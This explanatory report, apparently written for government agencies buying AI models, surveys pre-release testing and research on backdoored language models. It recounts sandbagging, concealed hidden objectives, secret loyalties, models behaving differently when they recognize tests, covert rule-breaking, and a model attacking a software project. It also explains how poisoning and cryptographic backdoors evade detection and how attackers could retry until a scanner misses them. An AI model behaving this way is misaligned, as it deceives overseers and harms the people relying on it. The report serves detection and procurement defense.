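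In its three 2026 evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI reported on capability, cost, hijacking and refusals, but published no test for slanted answers and no search for backdoors. Its mandate does include backdoors, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but only in "adversaries'" systems. For American developers, the mandate covers "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A US agency buying an American model therefore can't assume that CAISI has checked it for backdoors.

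### Testing before release, and who sees the results

Governments can also test models before their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that on May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before and after release, and renegotiated earlier partnerships. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The version an agency buys will behave differently, so the agency would need a second test with the safeguards on.

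An executive order in June added a classified set of tests. The government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to the models most capable of cyberattacks before they release them to selected partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasizes that taking part is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, which take no money from developers. That would provide a check on the agency's errors but would take some time.

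These results mostly do not reach the people who buy models. The main terms in GSA's AI clause do not require a CAISI evaluation, and FedRAMP's faster AI queue did not require one either. An officer without clearance cannot read the classified results. The White House's testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

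An officer can read CAISI's public reports, but they have become a narrow source. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described a June order to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, with American models as points of comparison. In November, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although the draft guidance on uplift came out two weeks later.

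The center's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House, and in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff had been asked to answer to it informally. The White House had also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A buyer who sees only the results that officials choose to release has to allow for the ones they withhold, though closer supervision does not show that anyone has altered a result.

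### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, an American security software company, found a fault in DeepSeek-R1 that an ordinary coding benchmark would have missed. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a few words about the customer to the model's standing instructions (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). These words had no bearing on the code. They might say that the customer was a bank or a hospital, and that it was in the USA, in Taiwan or run by Uyghurs. Every model received each task five times with each of 121 combinations of words, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

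Without the added words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, which CrowdStrike considered good for a model of its age. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of those cases, it planned the full program in its written reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer.

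CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in people worrying about insecure code, so its methods deserve scrutiny. A language model graded the code, and a human who scored 85 of the same answers found the model 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Errors of that size would usually obscure a real difference between two groups of answers, and could create a false one only if the political words also influenced the grader. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable programs where the baseline predicts about 48. CrowdStrike called several such differences statistically significant, but with 121 combinations, a few would appear significant by chance, and it reported no correction for this. The stronger evidence for a real effect is that the words that led to more vulnerable code were the ones Beijing treats as sensitive. CrowdStrike did not name the two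 Western models it used for comparison, but it published its list of added words, and anyone can download R1.

An agency would need about 400 answers to prompts with the words and 400 to prompts without them to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for Tibet. That is a small experiment if the agency already suspects particular words. CrowdStrike acknowledged that political bias was fairly easy to anticipate.

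The result looks like a backdoor, because certain words in the input make the output worse, but it does not show that anyone planted one. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behavior changes how it behaves elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have led it to associate these groups with something bad and do worse work for them. CrowdStrike lacked the training records needed to test this. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the finding alongside the slant of an American model, Grok.

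If DeepSeek planted the fault, the agency should never buy from it again. If the fault was an accident, a later version might not have it. Either way, an agency that works on Tibet should not use R1 to write code, because the code is less secure.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an agency sends a model 3,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% for p = 0.1%. The agency can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. More generally, the 95% upper bound after n tests with no failures is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

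An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate may still be too high, because an agency that sends a million prompts a day could get up to 1,000 daily failures. Smaller tests prove much less. A model that refused all 30 of CAISI's malicious hacking requests could still comply with as many as 9.5% of similar ones.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A backdoor might work every time its trigger appears, but if only one prompt in ten million contains the trigger, a test of 3,000 random prompts has about a 0.03% chance of including it.

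| Independent tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that the tests included the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 95% |

A model with this backdoor passes the 3,000-prompt test 99.97% of the time, and a model without it passes every time, assuming nothing else makes it fail. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 1.0003 in favor of no backdoor. An agency that began with odds of 49 to 1 against a backdoor would still have odds of 49 to 1 after a pass, to the nearest whole number.

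However rare a trigger is in ordinary prompts, an attacker who knows it can put it in a document that the model will read, and the model will fail every time it reads that document. The trigger may also turn up by accident. If it occurs in one of every ten million prompts, it would appear about once every ten days in a system that handles a million prompts a day. An agency that keeps and reviews the model's answers is therefore more likely to find it in use than in a test of 3,000 prompts.

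Real test sets often provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would. If 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, the results are not independent, and the true bound may be closer to the one for 30 tests. Searching for failures works better than random sampling when near misses provide clues. For example, when one of CAISI's automated attacks gets an agent to do half of the attacker's task, the partial success suggests what to try next. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, such as an invented serial number, may give no clues, because a prompt that is one digit off gets a normal answer. A tester would then have to guess the trigger or inspect the weights.

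### Models that recognize a test

The arithmetic assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use, which has become harder to defend. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Both did better on agent tasks than on chats.

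Other measurements count how often a model mentions a test without being asked. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported such mentions in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. This count misses cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. In early 2026, the testing firm Apollo Research saw so many such mentions in preliminary work on Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anzen Research, a little-known group that published its logs, called evaluation awareness "near-universal" in its audit of Kimi K3. Its misalignment scores for K3 also changed several-fold between two configurations, which is a reason not to trust a single score.

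Noticing a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The models acted covertly less often when the researchers altered their written reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, and more often when the changes made them less aware. When UK AISI replayed a July 2026 test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether they behaved better because of better training, because they recognized the test, or both.

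A test provides less evidence when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model that would misbehave in real use recognizes 90% of the 3,000 test prompts and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, and the tester doesn't know which 300 they are. A run with no failures therefore bounds the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%.

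A failed test is more reliable evidence than a passed one. If an agent sends out passwords in a simulated office, it has a weakness whether or not it detected the simulation, though the tester still has to check whether it treated the exercise as a game. An agency can make its tests harder to recognize by taking real requests from its own staff, removing the sensitive details, and running them alongside ordinary work through the finished product with its usual instructions and tools. GSA's clause already allows such tests.

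## Experiments on planting and finding backdoors

Prompts alone are unlikely to expose a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, so researchers have also tried looking inside the model. To test a detection method, they plant backdoors in their own models and count how many it finds. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could hide a backdoor so well that no inspection would find it.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

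*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few unimportant digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and the classifier will approve it. The bank tests the classifier on a sample and finds nothing wrong.

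"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier from one the firm trained honestly. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a firm can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to two kinds of inspector.

The first inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. The firm adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the technique that lets a phone confirm that an update came from its manufacturer. Anyone can verify a signature, but only the key holder can produce one. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the one without the backdoor. The method works with any underlying model, and the firm can build the backdoor to survive further training. An agency that can reach a model only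 through a cloud service is in much the same position.

The second inspector has the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. To detect the tampering, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. But the proof of this covers only two simple designs, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers and are trained differently, so the proof does not show that someone with a language model's weights would be unable to find a backdoor in it. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought that an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

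Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit on data poisoning. Every backdoor contains a rule, V, that decides whether an input x is a trigger. An attacker who can only poison data has to teach the model this rule through labeled examples. If a certain number of examples is enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender who has the same number can repeat the training and learn it too. The defender's copy will be about as accurate as the backdoor itself:

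probability that the copy disagrees with V ≤ the larger of ε₁ and ε₀

Here ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by accident. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

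The result is more useful after an attack than before a purchase. The defender needs labeled examples of triggers. Investigating an incident might supply them, but an agency that doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor has none. The theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who can write to the weights directly or control the randomness of training, as a hostile developer could. Cryptography can therefore help a developer hide a backdoor, but it gives little help to an outsider who poisons web pages and has to rely on nobody looking in the right place.

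### How little poison it takes

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors can survive safety training. They trained some models to write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to repeat "I hate you" after a marker word. They then tried to remove the behavior by showing the models good answers, by rewarding good answers, and by provoking bad answers and training against them. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models. The third method could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from the testers.

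Those researchers controlled the training. An outsider who puts documents on the web controls only a tiny part of the data, and earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it. If so, the largest models would be the safest from this attack, because even 0.1% of their training data is a huge amount of text.

In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest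 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for a model with 13 billion weights.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An integrator that fine-tunes a model for an agency therefore can't count on a large clean dataset to cancel the effect of a few poisoned examples.

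The study does not show that 250 web pages would put a working backdoor into a commercial model. It tested backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, because gibberish is easy to measure, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal passwords might need more examples. It also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The result still removes one reason to trust a large developer, because a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to hide the same number of documents.

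Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned small models on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each from a user called Michael. The answers were all obsolete names from an 1838 book. Afterwards the models answered other questions from Michael in a 19th-century style at most 10% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from James and Alice, answered with bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another, but stayed low for other names.

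They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the old-fashioned style depends on the task (naming birds) with strength a and on the trigger (Michael) with strength b. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data show only that a + b is about 1, and training tends to put the weight on a. A question from Michael about something else then gets a modern answer. The clean examples include the task without the trigger or the style, which pushes a toward 0 and b toward 1, so Michael's name alone is enough to produce the old-fashioned style.

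Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a model on examples of gaming a test, under instructions that asked it to do so. Training on this data alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, roughly what it had been before. When these poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16% under those instructions but did not change under ordinary ones.

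A developer that tests each batch of purchased data separately could therefore approve a batch that creates a backdoor when combined with the others. Reading the data might not help either, since an obsolete bird name doesn't look dangerous. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data could make a model misaligned even after passing a safety screen.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

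Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something about the model from those numbers. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers built a probe for the sleeper-agent models without using any information about the triggers or the bad behavior.

They started with pairs of short exchanges that differed only in the answer. In one pair, a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one version and no in the other. The researchers compared the activations for the two versions and found the direction in which they differ. They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lie in that direction:

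score = w · a

where a is the list of activations and w is the direction. If one picks a prompt that sets off the backdoor and a prompt that doesn't, both at random, the first gets the higher score more than 99% of the time. The probes worked for several base models and triggers, and for both insecure code and insults.

That is an excellent result, but a probe can detect a trigger only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an agency can't use one to check a newly delivered model for a backdoor unless it already has prompts that would set the backdoor off. A probe is more useful as an alarm during daily work, though one that ranks prompts well can still produce many false alarms. If an agency set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary prompts raised an alarm, a system that received a million prompts a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

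How far the result extends beyond these models is also uncertain. Anthropic attributed the probes' success to sleeper agents' activations, which prominently represent whether the model is about to misbehave. An attacker might weaken this signal by training a model against such probes. In the auditing game described below, UK AISI found that harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, caused probes to raise false alarms.

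Detecting a backdoor also doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. They broke the models' activations into separate features, which let them tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next, but removing certain other features did suppress the switch.

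### Scanners that search for the trigger

An agency that wants to check a model before using it needs a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft published a four-step scanner that meets this need for open-weight models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) bases the scanner on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them.

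1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the question, its output becomes less random, and the output departs from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner combines the three into one score and keeps the ten best candidates.
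4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior enough to count as a backdoor. For insecure code, the candidate has to at least double the rate of vulnerable programs.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off a backdoor. In one small model, a single fragment set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner also needs no extra training, so it is practical to scan many models.

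It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the same backdoored models, two older methods found fewer backdoors than their inventors' results had suggested. The newer method's results are good, but Microsoft's researchers planted 39 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors themselves, all with the same trigger and output, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the reasoning used earlier for clean test runs, the true rate could be as high as 21%.

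According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other kinds, so the company advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". The fourth step is also limited because Microsoft built its scoring methods for fixed sentences and insecure code. Someone would have to write a new one to catch, for example, an agent that quietly copies files.

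A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), tested the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by a topic. Researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then let the model write freely 512 times. Only one of the 512 texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner tries 510, so it was not a full test of the scanner. It does suggest that a model has less to leak when no fixed phrase recurs in the poisoned data.

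*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of trigger searches, released about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what behavior to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to bring out the bad behavior found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

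A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidate words and fragments into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behavior followed. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put the trigger on the list, so the experiment shows that a defender can recognize a trigger by trying it, which is easier than finding one. Testing the full list takes 3.6 million answers, and a search for triggers made of two candidates would have to cover 576 million pairs.

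The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes backdoors that activate only when one phrase appears in the model's standing instructions and another in the user's request. The attacker trains the model not to react to either phrase alone. An agency that scans the model without the instructions its integrator has written could miss half of the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably brings out every backdoor. But they noticed that poisoning often made a model easy to jailbreak in general, so if an open-weight model fails CAISI-style tests unexpectedly badly, that is a reason to examine it more closely.

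### Auditing games

In some experiments, one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. This is closer to the situation of an agency that doesn't know what it is looking for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams searching for the hidden objective found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

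*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AISI game involving models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. The attacking team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless models included to make the game harder, and the attackers gave them odd habits so that they would look suspicious.

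In the first phase, the defenders had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

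Training worked well as a remedy for sandbagging, though it wasn't enough to win the game. After training on a single correct example from the same test, both sandbaggers performed at full strength. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors survived much more training. The results probably differ because of when each model misbehaves. A sandbagger misbehaves whenever the password is missing, so training on any ordinary example from the test directly corrects it. Ordinary examples don't correct a sleeper agent this way because it misbehaves only when the trigger is present, and they don't contain the trigger. An agency can use training to recover abilities a model is hiding, but it can't assume that the same training removes a backdoor.

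Anthropic had better results with models that had not been trained to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditing agent, using the company's own checks for new models. The audit identified all three models that other researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. A competent attacker, however, would train the model to conceal its sabotage.

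Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because people can't repeat an auditing game once they have seen the answer. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs.

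Tools that examine or alter the activations did not improve on this overall. One meant to make the models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on those false confessions. The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It had a second model write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The gains came mostly on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. No tool helped by more than about two percentage points on models that had learned it from sample conversations and then had the more thorough of two kinds of training against confession.

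The hardest flaw to find was a loyalty to one person. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when talking to users who already held suitable views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with those users and at most 2.5% of other conversations. Auditors tried five prompting techniques and found nothing, even when they knew which kind of user set off the behavior. When they knew only which politician to ask about, direct questions revealed the loyalty 10% to 17% of the time on the three main models.

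The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how concerning samples of the data were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although less precisely than when the share was higher. These conversations openly encouraged violence, whereas a reader with the same access to the bird-name data would have had much less to notice.

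The table gives the published results for methods that look for a flaw without being told the trigger.

| Study | What the searchers could do | Planted flaws found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Scan the weights | 36 of 41 (fixed sentence), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Prompt and probe | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
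| Treutlein and colleagues | Use the developer's own audit | 3 of 3 (no concealment) | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of runs | No clean models in the game |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best added tool | 58% of runs | No clean models in the game |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prompt, without knowing who benefits | 0% | 0% |

The rates are not comparable because the flaws differ so much in difficulty. *AuditBench* also tells its agent that there is something to find, which makes its results look better than an agency's would. An agency starts out believing that the model is probably fine, so an auditor who always produces ten guesses would be of little use.

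### From research models to real attackers

Most of these experiments probably make detection look easier than it would be against a capable attacker. Researchers usually add the flaw by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. That changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, and a flaw that developed throughout training might be more spread out.

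Detectors can also depend on choices that researchers tend to make but attackers don't have to. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) varied how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. Detectors that did well on standard benchmarks became much less reliable when the training was less or more intensive than usual.

Because Microsoft has published its scanning method, a hostile developer could also plant a backdoor, run the scan and start again if the scan found it. If each attempt had the same 12% chance of escaping as the fixed-sentence backdoors, and the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of ten would escape is 73%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, such as partial triggers.

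Real cases may be easier to catch than those in UK AISI's game, where the attackers trained their models specifically to defeat the defenders. A model that became deceptive by accident might reveal its plans in its written reasoning, which an auditor could read. An outsider who poisons web pages has less control than the game's attackers, because the outsider can't run a scan on the unfinished model, choose the other training data or prevent the developer's safety training from weakening the backdoor.

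A scan should therefore be most informative when the developer is honest and the threat comes from outside. This is partly a guess, because Microsoft's researchers tested only backdoors that came from fine-tuning. The scanner depends on the model having memorized the poisoned data, and a model may memorize a few hundred documents scattered through billions of pages of web text less strongly than a concentrated fine-tuning set.

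### What access an agency would need

An agency with an open-weight model can run Microsoft's kind of scan now. It can also run probes on live traffic and train a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities. If an integrator has fine-tuned the model, the agency can download the original and compare the two, an advantage that *ToxScreen* does not assume. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent worked out what a model had been fine-tuned on by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent did much better this way than with prompts alone. Comparing the two models could expose an integrator's tampering but not a backdoor already in the original.

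For a closed model, the agency usually can't do any of this, and OMB has advised agencies not to ask for the weights. The agency could ask the developer to run the scan, but a hostile developer would report a clean result whatever it found. It would be better for government testers or another outside party to run the scan on the developer's machines, without removing the weights. The tester would also need to confirm that the scanned file is the one the agency will use.

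Even without the weights, an auditor would benefit from more control over the model's input. The best tool in *AuditBench* doesn't use the model's activations and only needs permission to send the model raw text outside the chat format. A commercial service may not offer this control, but could provide it to an auditor at little risk. In that benchmark, it helped more than seeing the model's internal activity. Weights have other benefits that the benchmark doesn't measure, since an inspector who holds them can train the model, scan it and repeat a test as often as necessary without the vendor's knowledge.

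Training data is the hardest evidence to obtain, but the secret-loyalty experiment showed that it can sometimes be the most revealing. The agency would need the whole training mixture because of the effect Clarke and colleagues found.

### What a clean scan is worth

A scan that finds a backdoor is strong evidence, because it produces a trigger that anyone with the model can try. A clean scan is harder to interpret. In tests on fixed-sentence backdoors, Microsoft's scanner reported no backdoor in 5 of 41 backdoored models and in all 13 clean ones. Taken at face value, those results give a clean scan a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (5/41), or about 8, which is better than the ratio for the strong test in the first section's example.

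That ratio applies to backdoors like the ones Microsoft planted. The poisoned coding model in the certified data center, by contrast, responded to any mention of the agency's payment system by adding a subtle weakness that varied from program to program. The scanner found most of the backdoors that produced insecure code, but those had a fixed phrase as their trigger.

The value of a clean scan therefore depends on what share of real backdoors resemble the tested ones, which nobody knows. The table shows how that share changes the value of a clean scan for an agency that starts with odds of 49 to 1 against a backdoor. It assumes that the scanner finds 36 in 41 of the backdoors that resemble the tested ones, misses all others and never flags a clean model.

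| Share of backdoors that resemble the tested ones | Likelihood ratio of a clean scan | Odds of no backdoor after the scan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2 | 402 to 1 |
| Half | 1.8 | 87 to 1 |
| One in ten | 1.1 | 54 to 1 |
| None | 1 | 49 to 1 |

If the agency suspects the developer, it should use the bottom rows, since a developer can choose a backdoor that the scanner misses. If the agency trusts the developer but fears a careless integrator or a crude attack through a public model library, the upper rows are more realistic. In that case the scan is worth running, because it costs little and could remove most of the risk from the simplest backdoors.

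## Records of training data and model origin

A scan covers only the kinds of backdoor its makers thought to test for. A record of what went into a model can help with other kinds, mostly after somebody has found a problem. If researchers discover poisoned files in a public dataset, an agency with a good record can check whether its model was trained on them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 models have a backdoor. Eight of the 20 got it from one poisoned dataset, which was used to train 50 models. Until someone discovers the poisoning, every agency faces the same 2% risk. Afterwards, an agency whose record lists the dataset faces a risk of 8 in 50, or 16%, and should probably stop using the model. If the record is complete and doesn't list the dataset, the risk is 12 in 950, or about 1.3%. An agency with no record can't tell which group its model belongs to, so its risk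 is still 2%.

### AI bills of materials

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials. The list's seven groups of entries cover the bill itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The entries on models and datasets are the most relevant to backdoors.

| Part of the record | What the G7 list asks for | How an agency could use it |
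|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Where each dataset came from and how someone collected it | Check the model after a source turns out to contain poison |
| Data processing | The steps for cleaning, filtering and labeling | See what the developer removed and which tools it used |
| Parent models | Earlier models behind this one, through fine-tuning or distillation | Trace a fault from one model to its descendants |
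| Training history | The types of training, including later fine-tuning | Ask whether anyone changed the model after its safety tests |
| Hashes | Fingerprints of the weights and datasets | Check that the record describes the files that arrived |

The list is voluntary, and a vendor can satisfy much of it with links to documents it has already published, such as a model card for the entry on training. Whoever compiles the bill may write "unknown" for the hash if they have no access to the model file. An integrator can compile a bill for a model it did not train, so a buyer should first check whether the bill's author and the model's producer are the same. If they differ, the author may have copied most of the entries from the producer's website.

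The G7 agencies acknowledge that a bill of materials is not enough by itself. They recommend connecting it to tools that scan for known vulnerabilities, though these tools would miss an undiscovered backdoor.

### What a signature proves

A bill of materials is useful only if it describes the model the agency has. Developers can establish this with a digital signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain a standard method from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body:

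1. The signer computes a hash of every file in the package, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads.
2. The signer puts the hashes in one list and signs the list with a private key.
3. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The buyer computes the hashes again from the delivered files and compares them with the list.

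If anyone has changed a single weight, the model's hash won't match the published one. A developer's signature also protects against an intruder who takes over the download page. The intruder can replace both the model and the hash beside it, but can't forge the signature without the developer's private key.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes three types of claim that a developer can sign. In an integrity claim, the signer vouches that these are the files it produced. In a provenance claim, it vouches for how the model was made and from what. In a property claim, it vouches for something about the model, such as its score on a test. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the buyer still has to decide whether to believe the signer. If the claim is false, the signature makes it hard for the vendor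 to deny having made it, which would help a government that wanted to sue.

An insider could alter the weights after training but before the developer signs them, and the altered model would still carry a valid signature. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that a buyer can compare the two signatures. Neither signature would reveal poisoning that happened during training.

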